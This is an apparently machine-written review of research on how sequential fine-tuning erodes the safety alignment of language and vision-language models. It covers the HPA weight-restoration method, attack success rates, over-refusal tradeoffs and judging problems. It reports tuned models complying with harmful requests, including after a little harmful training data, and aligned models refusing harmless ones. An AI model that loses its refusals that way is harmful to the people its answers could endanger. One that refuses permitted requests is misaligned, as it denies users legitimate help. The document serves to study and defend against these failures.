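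In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) filtered both the text and the images before adapting Llama-2-7B-Chat. The model's ASR on text requests still rose from 10.4% to 54.4%, while its general language ability hardly changed. On harmful requests that included images, the ASR was 96.2%. Developers therefore have to add safety training that includes images, and HPA is designed to preserve its effects.

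### Six visual tasks and a safety-aligned start

Each example in a visual instruction task has an image, an instruction and an answer. In a driving task, the model gets a street image from a car's front camera and a question about the object at certain coordinates, and the correct answer is "white small car". *Continual Instruction Tuning for Large Multimodal Models* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first benchmark that presents such tasks in sequence, but measured only how well models kept their performance on the tasks.

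Wang, Che and colleagues used six tasks, in this order: questions about driving scenes (AD), naming the object in a photo (ImageNet), captioning photos (Flickr30k), questions about stock charts (Fin), school science questions (ScienceQA), and questions about text in images (TextVQA). Each has about 10,000 training examples.

They started from LLaVA-v1.5-7B before its instruction tuning, because the tuning data might overlap with the six tasks. They aligned it on SPA-VL, a safety preference dataset, and on VLGuard, which Zong and colleagues built from 2,000 training images. About half of those images are harmful in themselves. Each of the others comes with one harmless and one harmful instruction.

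Three test sets measure safety, and all of them mix images and text:

| Test set | Requests | ASR of the aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| VLGuard, harmless image with a harmful instruction | 558 | 0.2% |
| VLGuard, harmful image | 442 | 2.0% |
| Ch3EF, human-annotated requests from 12 domains | 487 | 6.4% |

Ch3EF is the most independent of the three, since the model trained on other examples from VLGuard.

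This study counts an attack as successful whenever the model fails to give a safe response, even if the response isn't harmful. In one example, a user asks which weaknesses in a pictured person's routine someone could exploit, and the plainly tuned model replies that the person's quickest escape route is to run out of the house. The paper presents this as lost safety, though the answer is of little use to a criminal. The study's attack success rates may therefore look worse than those from studies whose judges look for harmful content.

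### How HPA scores the weights

HPA runs after training on each task. It merges the LoRA adapter into the model and compares each layer's new weight matrix $W_t$ with the matrix $W_{t-1}$ from before the task. It then selects, column by column, which weights to restore.

Every weight gets a safety score and a task score. For the weight in row $i$ and column $j$ they are

$$\varepsilon_{ij} = \frac{(W_{t-1,ij} - W_{t,ij})^2}{[H_s^{-1}]_{jj}}, \qquad \zeta_{ij} = \frac{(W_{t,ij} - W_{t-1,ij})^2}{[H_t^{-1}]_{jj}}$$

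The formula comes from network pruning, where it estimates how much the loss rises when one deletes a weight. HPA applies it to the change in a weight instead. The matrix $H = 2X^\top X$ summarizes the inputs $X$ that the layer receives on calibration examples, which are eight harmful image requests for $H_s$ and 128 examples from the new task for $H_t$. The denominator is small when the input to column $j$ matters on those examples and other inputs can't replace it. The original aligned model writes the refusals for the eight safety examples, so the provider needs none of the alignment data.

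The two numerators are identical, so a column that the task changed a lot tends to score high on both safety and task. The paper finds a large overlap between the two sets of high-scoring columns.

### How HPA chooses what to put back

HPA averages the scores over each column. It wants to restore a share $p$ of the columns, from 15% in the first layer down to 5% in the last, because layers near the output tend to hold more task-specific knowledge. It marks the top $2p$ columns by safety score and the top $2p$ by task score. Columns that are only in the safety set go back to their old values first. If that isn't enough, HPA fills the remaining places from the columns in both sets, choosing those with the highest balancing score

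$$\phi_j = \bar\varepsilon_j - \alpha\,\bar\zeta_j$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ lies between 0.4 and 0.8. It is lower in layers where the safety scores are large compared with the task scores, which gives safety more weight there.

Here is an invented layer with eight columns, of which HPA restores two. It marks four columns by each score, and $\alpha$ is 0.6.

| Column | Safety score | Task score | Marked for | $\phi$ | Result |
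|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10 | Both | 3.0 | Keeps new values |
| 2 | 7 | 2 | Safety | – | Restored |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | Both | 3.6 | Restored |
| 4 | 5 | 9 | Both | −0.4 | Keeps new values |
| 5 | 3 | 5 | Task | – | Keeps new values |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | Neither | – | Keeps new values |
| 7 | 2 | 1 | Neither | – | Keeps new values |
| 8 | 1 | 2 | Neither | – | Keeps new values |

Ranking by the safety score alone would have restored columns 1 and 2. Ranking by the balancing score leaves column 1 unchanged because the new task depends on it most.

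The old values come from the model after the previous task, so small losses can build up as they can in SafeAnchor.

### The orthogonality constraint

Before the columns that keep new values go into the final model, HPA adjusts them to reduce forgetting of earlier tasks. With $\Delta W = W_t - W_{t-1}$, it computes

$$\tilde W_t = W_t - \frac{\langle \Delta W, W_{t-1}\rangle}{\|W_{t-1}\|_F^2}\, W_{t-1}$$

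where $\langle \Delta W, W_{t-1}\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries. This removes the part of the update that points along the old weight matrix.

HPA's constraint is much weaker than O-LoRA's, which keeps a new adapter perpendicular to every direction that earlier adapters used. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights can change in 16.8 million independent directions, and HPA rules out only the one that scales the whole matrix up or down. Most updates should have almost no component in that direction.

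### Safety and task scores after six tasks

The comparison includes two standard continual-learning methods (EWC and replay), two methods designed to reduce forgetting in vision-language models (SEFE and Model Tailor), and two safety methods for text models (SPPFT and Safe Delta). SPPFT freezes the layers that seem to matter most for safety, and Safe Delta edits the weight changes after training.

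| Method | Average task score | Backward transfer | Harmful instruction | Harmful image | Ch3EF | Mean ASR | Mean ASR with 0.1% harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned model | 11.8 | – | 0.2 | 2.0 | 6.4 | 2.9 | – |
| Plain | 65.7 | −25.6 | 76.9 | 25.3 | 25.5 | 42.6 | 58.2 |
| EWC | 65.9 | −24.9 | 76.7 | 24.9 | 25.5 | 42.4 | 59.5 |
| Replay | 69.3 | −21.4 | 60.4 | 12.9 | 19.9 | 31.1 | 55.5 |
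| SEFE | 66.5 | −20.8 | 79.8 | 22.2 | 25.5 | 42.5 | 46.8 |
| Model Tailor | 68.8 | −10.3 | 60.2 | 7.9 | 16.7 | 28.3 | 40.5 |
| SPPFT | 61.1 | −29.8 | 78.0 | 48.0 | 13.1 | 46.4 | 64.0 |
| Safe Delta | 73.3 | −6.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 9.2 | 5.0 | 24.3 |
| HPA | 75.7 | −4.9 | 0.7 | 4.3 | 9.2 | 4.8 | 7.2 |

When the data is clean, HPA and Safe Delta are practically tied on safety, differing by about four requests out of 1,487.

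Safe Delta and HPA differ when 0.1% of each task's data is harmful, or about ten examples per task. Safe Delta's model then answered 50.9% of the harmful instructions about harmless images, while HPA's answered 1.4%. On harmful images both rates were 5.7%, so nearly all of HPA's advantage comes from harmful instructions about harmless images. HPA's ASR on Ch3EF rose to 14.6%, more than twice the starting rate, so HPA protects the model less well on the set that least resembles its alignment data.

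The average task score includes Flickr30k caption scores, which go up to 155.6, so it isn't a percentage. The caption scores probably measure similarity to reference captions on a scale that can exceed 100. Without Flickr30k, HPA still has a higher average than Safe Delta, 61.9 to 59.6. This lead comes almost entirely from ImageNet, where HPA scored 60.5 and Safe Delta 46.4. HPA scored about a point lower than Safe Delta on each of the last three tasks.

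HPA's backward transfer is only slightly negative, but that measure does not capture a loss in learning. Models tuned on each task separately averaged 87.1. The reported figures imply that the HPA model averaged about 79.8 right after each task, compared with about 87.0 under plain tuning. So nearly two thirds of HPA's shortfall against separate tuning comes from learning the tasks less well, and the rest from forgetting.

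### Which part of HPA matters

In their ablation, Wang, Che and colleagues switched the components on one by one. The first row matches the plain run with 0.1% harmful data, so they seem to have used that condition.

| Configuration | Average task score | Backward transfer | Mean ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66.7 | −24.3 | 58.2 |
| Safety score only | 73.5 | −5.8 | 6.0 |
| Balancing score only | 74.2 | −5.2 | 11.5 |
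| Both scores | 74.8 | −7.0 | 9.7 |
| Both scores and orthogonality (HPA) | 76.6 | −3.9 | 7.2 |

Restoring the columns with the highest safety scores gave the safest model and removed most of the forgetting. The rest of HPA raised the task score by 3.1 points and ASR by 1.2 points. The paper says combining the two scores maintained safety, but ASR rose from 6.0% to 9.7%.

The orthogonality constraint removes so little that its gain is surprising. The tables don't show variation between runs, so differences of 2 or 3 points may be noise.

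A more important missing comparison is restoring the columns with the largest changes without using any safety examples. The safety score includes the size of the change, so the method mostly restores the columns that the task changed most, and this comparison would show how much the eight examples contribute. Increasing the number of examples from eight to 16 lowered the mean ASR from 7.2% to 5.9%, which suggests that they contribute something, though larger sets of up to 128 brought no further gain.

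The team also tested two other task orders, in which HPA ended with mean ASRs of 7.4% and 5.5%, compared with 62.5% and 61.9% for plain tuning. According to the paper, HPA did best on every measure, but in the first of these orders plain tuning had the higher average task score, 85.2 against 79.5.

### What the safety tests leave out

HPA keeps the aligned model's behavior, including any tendency to refuse harmless requests. The two datasets used to align this model, VLGuard and SPA-VL, both raised that tendency in experiments by Lee and colleagues. Tuning on VLGuard after the visual training cut the text ASR to 0.7% but raised the share of harmless XSTest requests that the model refused from 19.6% to 73.2%. Preference training on SPA-VL raised that share from 14.4% to 42.0% on another model. VLGuard's test set can be used to check for this tendency, since it also pairs its 558 harmless images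 with harmless instructions.

The study has no text-only safety test either. A model can be much safer on image requests than on text requests. When Lee and colleagues mixed VLGuard into the visual training, the ASR fell to 3.1% on image requests but was still 44.8% on text requests.

The gap can also go in the opposite direction, with more misalignment on questions that include images. Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, tuned Google's Gemma3-4B on about 1,500 image-text examples of racial stereotyping, all harmful. A language model then rated Gemma's answers to unrelated questions on a misalignment scale from 0 to 100. Gemma scored 70.7 on questions with images and 41.2 on questions without, though the two sets contain different questions, so the images may not explain the whole gap. Further tuning on about 2,000 safe examples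 lowered the score on questions with images only to 40.8. Text models have sometimes recovered far more after tuning on ten refusals, though their safety had been damaged in different ways. Gulati and Raval tested one harmful update and no sequence of updates.

### Comparison with text-only models

As in the text-only studies, harmless tasks damaged safety, a little harmful data made the damage worse, and EWC barely helped. Guo and colleagues also found EWC weaker than most safety-specific methods, though Bach and colleagues got a clear benefit from it on one of three models. EWC may have failed here because this LLaVA model had not already trained on many visual tasks together. In tests by He and colleagues, penalties on weight changes worked only on models that had.

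Task order had little effect under plain tuning, where the final mean ASR stayed between 58% and 62% over three orders. In text studies, Guo and colleagues also saw little effect, but Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found a spread of about 18 points on Mistral-7B.

Only Wang, Che and colleagues have tested safety retention over a sequence with harmful images, or with a small amount of harmful data in every task. Their results come from a single 7-billion-parameter model. They didn't test replayed refusals or stored logits, which gave the best results on text in the experiments of Alssum and colleagues. The aligned model could write the refusals for a replay buffer, just as it writes the eight refusals that HPA uses. HPA doesn't depend on images, so one could also run it on the text tasks of Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, where the evaluation includes over-refusal.

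## Why the studies report different losses of safety

The table lists the studies that tested whether a model still refuses harmful requests after further tuning. An attack is adaptive if the attacker adjusts it to the particular model, for instance by searching for words that make that model comply.

| Study | Models | Updates | Safety test | What counts as a failure, and the judge | Over-refusal measured | Adaptive attacks |
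|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (TRACE) | Llama-2-Chat 7B and 13B | 8 | 178 hate-speech requests | Answer worse than the base model's, GPT-4 | No | No |
| Alssum and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2B | 1 | Three sets of harmful requests | Successful attack, Llama Guard 3 | Yes | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B | 1 | AdvBench | Harmful answer, a language model | Only before the update | No |
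| Wang, Che and colleagues | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 6 | 1,487 requests with images | Any answer that is not safe | No | No |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat, Mistral-7B-Instruct | 3 to 5 | Average of HarmBench refusals, truthfulness and bias | Missing refusal, Llama Guard on the safety probe | No | Yes, with a short search |
| Bach and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B | 4 | AdvBench | Successful attack | No | Jailbreak prompts on one model |
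| Ruellan and Benavides-Prado | Mistral-7B-Instruct, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-9B-IT | 3 | HarmBench and three other sets | Harmful answer, HarmBench classifier | Yes | No |

No two rows have the same combination of models, test and judge, so the difference between two studies' losses means little. Some apparent conflicts shrink once the scores are on the same scale.

### Mostly ties in 2023, a large loss in 2026

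Wang and colleagues found that after training on eight tasks, most safety comparisons with the base model were ties. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained newer models on three of the same tasks, and the attack success rate rose by 16.6 points on Mistral and 27.7 points on Llama.

A judge that compared the tuned model's answers with the base model's only for harm would rate most pairs as ties, even for Llama. Llama's ASR rose from 5.8% to 33.5%, so the tuned model must lose at least 27.7% of the comparisons. If the two models never fulfill the same request, it loses 33.5% and wins 5.8%. Ties therefore make up between 60.7% and 72.3% of the comparisons, so a study could correctly report that most answers tied even though the tuned model fulfills about a third of harmful requests.

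A gap remains after this correction. The win and loss shares published for TRACE imply that ASR rose by about 2 points under full fine-tuning and 14 under LoRA, compared with a rise of 27.7 points for Llama.

**Different test prompts** explain some of the variation between studies. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested the same tuned models on four sets of harmful prompts, using the same judge. The table gives the mean ASR over all six task orders, before and after plain tuning.

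| Requests | Mistral | Rise | Llama | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 52.1 → 68.7 | 16.6 | 5.8 → 33.5 | 27.7 |
| AdvBench | 35.8 → 66.3 | 30.5 | 1.2 → 12.8 | 11.6 |
| JailbreakBench | 41.0 → 73.5 | 32.5 | 3.0 → 25.3 | 22.3 |
| OR-Bench, harmful part | 43.1 → 75.8 | 32.7 | 4.1 → 28.6 | 24.5 |

Of the four test sets, HarmBench shows the largest rise for Llama and the smallest for Mistral, so no set is the strictest for both models. On AdvBench, Llama's rise is close to the 14 points implied for LoRA in TRACE. None of the four sets is limited to hate speech, so the effect of limiting a set in that way is still unknown.

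**The choice of model** matters at least as much. Gemma's ASR rose by only 6.4 points under the same tasks, requests and judge. Nobody has tested Llama-2-Chat with this design, but the SafeAnchor experiments showed that it can lose safety under sequential tuning.

**Training settings** have the most direct evidence, because Qi and colleagues found that higher learning rates and smaller batches did more damage to the safety of Llama-2-7B-Chat itself. The LoRA runs in TRACE used a learning rate of 0.0001 and batches of 128, for about 1,600 steps over eight tasks. The 2026 runs used twice that learning rate and batches of 16, for about 2,800 steps over three tasks. Given Qi and colleagues' finding, the 2026 runs should do more damage. The damage from full fine-tuning in TRACE is harder to predict, because those runs changed every weight but used a tenth of the LoRA learning rate.

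Task order doesn't explain the gap. One of the six orders in the 2026 study was code, then science questions, then German news, the same relative order as in TRACE. With that order, ASR rose by 21.7 points on Mistral and 27.9 on Llama.

No one has tested how much the **judge** affects the reported losses. This would be easy to measure, because Ruellan and Benavides-Prado released the models' answers along with the judge's labels. Someone could give GPT-4 the base and tuned models' answers to each request, as in TRACE, and count the ties.

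### Whether task order matters

In tests by Guo and colleagues, plain LoRA finished with a safety score between 40.5 and 44.9 in all six orders of medicine, law and code, a range of 4.4 points. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found a range of 32.5 points on Llama, with final ASRs from 19.6% to 52.1% depending on the order.

Part of the difference comes from the score. Refusals make up one third of the SafeAnchor score, so if only refusals varied with task order, a range of 4.4 points would mean a range of 13.2 points in the refusal rate. That is still far below Llama's range but closer to Mistral's 18.3.

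The measured effect of task order also depends on which harmful requests are used. In the 2026 study, the standard deviation of Llama's ASR across the six orders was 12.2 points on HarmBench, 10.5 on JailbreakBench, 5.1 on OR-Bench and 4.6 on AdvBench. Guo and colleagues report a standard deviation of 1.6 across orders, or 4.8 if only refusals varied. Testing Llama only on AdvBench would have shown about the same sensitivity to order as they found. But the choice of test set can't fully explain the difference, because they used HarmBench, where the 2026 study found the largest effect on Llama.

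Chance explains little of the variation. Guo and colleagues averaged five runs per order, while the other study ran each of its six orders once. The results for those six orders spanned 32.5 points. The standard deviation across seeds on Llama was 2.5 points, and six runs with that much noise would typically span about 6 points.

The tasks are the likeliest source of the rest. In the 2026 study, the final ASR depended heavily on which task came last:

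| Last task | Mistral, mean ASR | Llama, mean ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 75.4 | 47.7 |
| German news | 68.2 | 30.9 |
| Python code | 62.5 | 22.1 |

The ranking is the same on both models, and it held again on Mistral with a second seed. In the SafeAnchor study, the final task made hardly any difference, with averages of 40.9 for orders ending in medicine, 43.2 for code and 44.0 for law. All three tasks were in English, and two consisted of professional questions. The 2026 tasks mixed languages and asked for a line of Python, a German text, or an answer letter with reasons. Order may matter more when the tasks teach very different forms of answer, but no experiment has varied the forms of answer while keeping the rest fixed.

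Training on two more domains lowered the safety score from 43.6 to 24.9, so plain LoRA had not already erased all the safety there was to lose. A total loss of safety therefore cannot explain why every task order ended at the same level.

The studies do agree that task order makes little difference when a method protects safety. Across the orders tested, SafeAnchor finished between 83.9 and 85.2, and DER++ finished with an ASR between 0.8% and 2.1% on Llama and between 6.2% and 8.8% on Mistral.

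### How much a needless refusal counts

Replaying stored refusals (ER) gave the lowest ASR in the three-task study and some of the worst over-refusal rates (ORR). To rank it against the other methods, one has to decide how many needless refusals are as bad as one harmful answer. Call that number $k$. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, the cost of a method is

$$\text{cost} = k \times \text{ASR} + \text{ORR}$$

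On Mistral, with harmless requests from the hard part of OR-Bench and $k = 1$, the total is 46.7 + 18.1 = 64.8 for DER and 1.0 + 66.4 = 67.4 for ER. Lower is better, so DER, which matches the base model's logits, has a slight advantage. With $k = 2$, ER is far ahead, with a total of $2 \times 1.0 + 66.4 = 68.4$ against $2 \times 46.7 + 18.1 = 111.5$ for DER.

The next table shows which of the four training conditions is cheapest for several values of $k$, calculated from the averages that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado report.

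| Model and harmless requests | $k = 0.5$ | $k = 1$ | $k = 2$ | $k = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, OR-Bench-hard | Plain | DER | ER | ER |
| Mistral, XSTest | DER++ | DER++ | ER | ER |
| Llama, OR-Bench-hard | Plain | Plain | DER++ | DER++ |
| Llama, XSTest | DER | DER | DER++ | DER++ |

Every method scores best in at least one comparison. At $k = 1$, on both models, changing only the set of harmless requests changes which method scores best. Plain tuning scores best in two of the Llama comparisons because it removed most of the base model's over-refusal on OR-Bench-hard.

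A study that reports only ASR effectively sets $k$ to infinity. ER then ranks first on both models, though on Llama it leads DER++ by 0.2 points, which is less than one request out of 240. Readers can't rank SafeAnchor or gradient filtering at any finite $k$ without their over-refusal rates.

The right $k$ also depends on the mix of requests a service receives and how much damage each kind of error does. If a service receives ten harmless but risky-sounding requests for every harmful one, and a harmful answer does 20 times the damage of a needless refusal, then $k = 2$. A children's homework helper and a tool for security researchers would differ in both, so their developers could reasonably choose different methods from the same results.

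### When the tuned model stops making sense

All these comparisons assume that the judge can read the answers. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that this assumption can fail after ordinary tuning.

In one study, researchers objected that earlier work used arbitrary training settings. A company would normally train until the model does well on its task, so they chose the settings by task accuracy and then measured safety. They tuned four chat models (Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B) on one dataset at a time. Four of the datasets have answers that a program can check: GSM8K math problems, 10,000 science questions with reasoning, ARC multiple-choice science questions, and BoolQ true-or-false reading questions. The fifth is Alpaca, a general instruction set. They tried LoRA ranks of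 16 and 64, with adapters on either two matrices per layer or all linear ones, and saved the model after each of five epochs.

The safety test has 1,840 harmful questions from four sources. Llama Guard 3 judged whether each answer was harmful, and a Mistral model trained on 2,640 human-labeled examples judged whether the tested model had complied.

The table gives the share of answers that Llama Guard classified as harmful, for the base model and for the tuned model with the best task accuracy.

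| Model | Base | Math | Science with reasoning | ARC | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1B | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 17.1 |
| Llama-8B | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| Qwen-4B | 27.0 | 8.5 | 14.2 | 48.7 | 5.2 |
| Qwen-8B | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 35.8 | 7.1 |

Most changes in safety are small, and Qwen-4B usually became safer. The two large increases in unsafe replies are both on ARC, where the correct output is a single letter. The researchers read the answers and found that models tuned on ARC or BoolQ often replied to the safety questions with a letter or a single word too. When asked how to destroy the evidence of a murder, one tuned model replied "FALSE", and Llama Guard labeled the reply unsafe.

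If misjudged one-letter answers account for most of Qwen-8B's 29-point rise, then an error by the judge can be as large as the loss of safety that other studies report. Across the Qwen-4B models, the share of answers judged harmful rose with perplexity. The team measured perplexity with GPT-2 as a sign of incoherent text, and recommends always reporting it next to safety scores. It is a useful but crude warning sign, since a one-letter answer can have high perplexity without being garbled, and repetitive nonsense can have low perplexity.

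The second judge's scores differed from the first's even on Alpaca, where answers are long and unlikely to be incoherent. Compliance was generally higher than harmfulness, because a model can answer a harmful question without providing dangerous information. For Llama-1B, the two measures often moved in opposite directions during training. The results also depended on the source of the questions. After math training, Llama-8B was much safer than its base model on SORRY-Bench, one of the four sources, but less safe on a set of BeaverTails questions selected for harmful intent.

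They also found that safety usually got worse in the first two epochs and then partly recovered. That might explain some of the variation among the sequential studies, which stop training at different points. Bach and colleagues trained for one epoch per task, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained for three, and the LoRA runs in TRACE lasted three to seven.

Choosing the checkpoint by accuracy also changes how Safe LoRA compares with ordinary LoRA. On math, the safest Llama-8B checkpoint with Safe LoRA had 2.5% harmful answers but only 49.7% accuracy, compared with 6.9% and 68.5% for ordinary LoRA. The most accurate Safe LoRA checkpoint had 3.2% harmful answers and 67.8% accuracy, so almost all of the apparent loss of accuracy came from the choice of checkpoint. But for Qwen-8B on the science questions, the most accurate Safe LoRA checkpoint was worse than ordinary LoRA on both measures.

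Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested one update at a time, so they don't show how often incoherence appears after a sequence, but the sequential studies show worrying signs of it. When GPT-4 compared the answers in TRACE, the 13B LoRA model had just finished training on German news. At that point, the model scored zero on labeling monetary-policy texts and 12.4% on a Chinese task with three options, where guessing would give about 33%.

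The direction of the error depends on the judge. A reply of "C" to a harmful request would probably count as a tie in TRACE. The HarmBench classifier detects harmful content, so it would probably not flag the reply. Llama Guard often labels such replies unsafe, and the vision-language study counts any answer that isn't safe. The same broken model could therefore look safe in one row of the first table and dangerous in another.

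Few of the studies check whether the answers to harmful requests make sense. Guo and colleagues graded ordinary conversation and Wang and colleagues compared helpfulness, but neither team checked this. Bach and colleagues tested commonsense reasoning, but a model can pick the right option without being able to write a coherent paragraph. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado didn't check coherence either, but anyone can compute perplexity on the answers they released. Zhang and colleagues came closest, by having a language model rate how specific and usable the harmful content in each answer was.

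A model that answers everything with a letter isn't necessarily safe, because someone could rewrite a harmful request as a multiple-choice question, and the letter would then answer it. For this reason, Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest converting safety tests into the format of the tuning task.

### Keeping the base model's safety or improving on it

Retention measures a model's safety relative to its own starting point, so a model that starts with poor safety can still score well. Suppose one model refuses 98 of 100 harmful requests and another refuses 50. If both retain 94% of their refusals, the first now fulfills about 8 requests and the second 53.

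The comparison can even reverse the ranking of losses. By points of ASR, plain tuning hurt Llama more than Mistral in the three-task study, 27.7 against 16.6. As a share of the requests that the base model did not fulfill, it hurt Mistral more:

$$\frac{100 - 68.7}{100 - 52.1} = 65\% \text{ kept on Mistral}, \qquad \frac{100 - 33.5}{100 - 5.8} = 71\% \text{ kept on Llama}$$

The same formula gives a retention of 207% for ER on Mistral because ER added refusals that the base model never had, so "retention" is no longer a sensible name for this result.

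DER preserves the base model's faults even though Ruellan and Benavides-Prado filtered the buffer to hold only harmful prompts that the base model refused and harmless ones that it answered. Matching the base model on prompts it already handles well does not train the tuned model to handle other prompts better.

Retention methods can also undo useful changes. In experiments by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, tuning Qwen-4B on math lowered its share of harmful answers from 27.0% to 8.5%. A method that pulled the model back toward its base would probably have left it less safe than plain tuning did.

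The alternative is to set a target that doesn't depend on the base model. Suppose a provider wants an ASR of at most 5% on HarmBench and an ORR of at most 15% on XSTest. After the three tasks, DER (4.9% ASR, 4.5% ORR) and DER++ (1.4% ASR, 10.5% ORR) both meet that target on Llama. No method meets it on Mistral, where DER++ comes closest with an ASR of 7.1% and an ORR of 17.3%. DER retains the base model's behavior best on Mistral but misses the ASR target by more than 40 percentage points.
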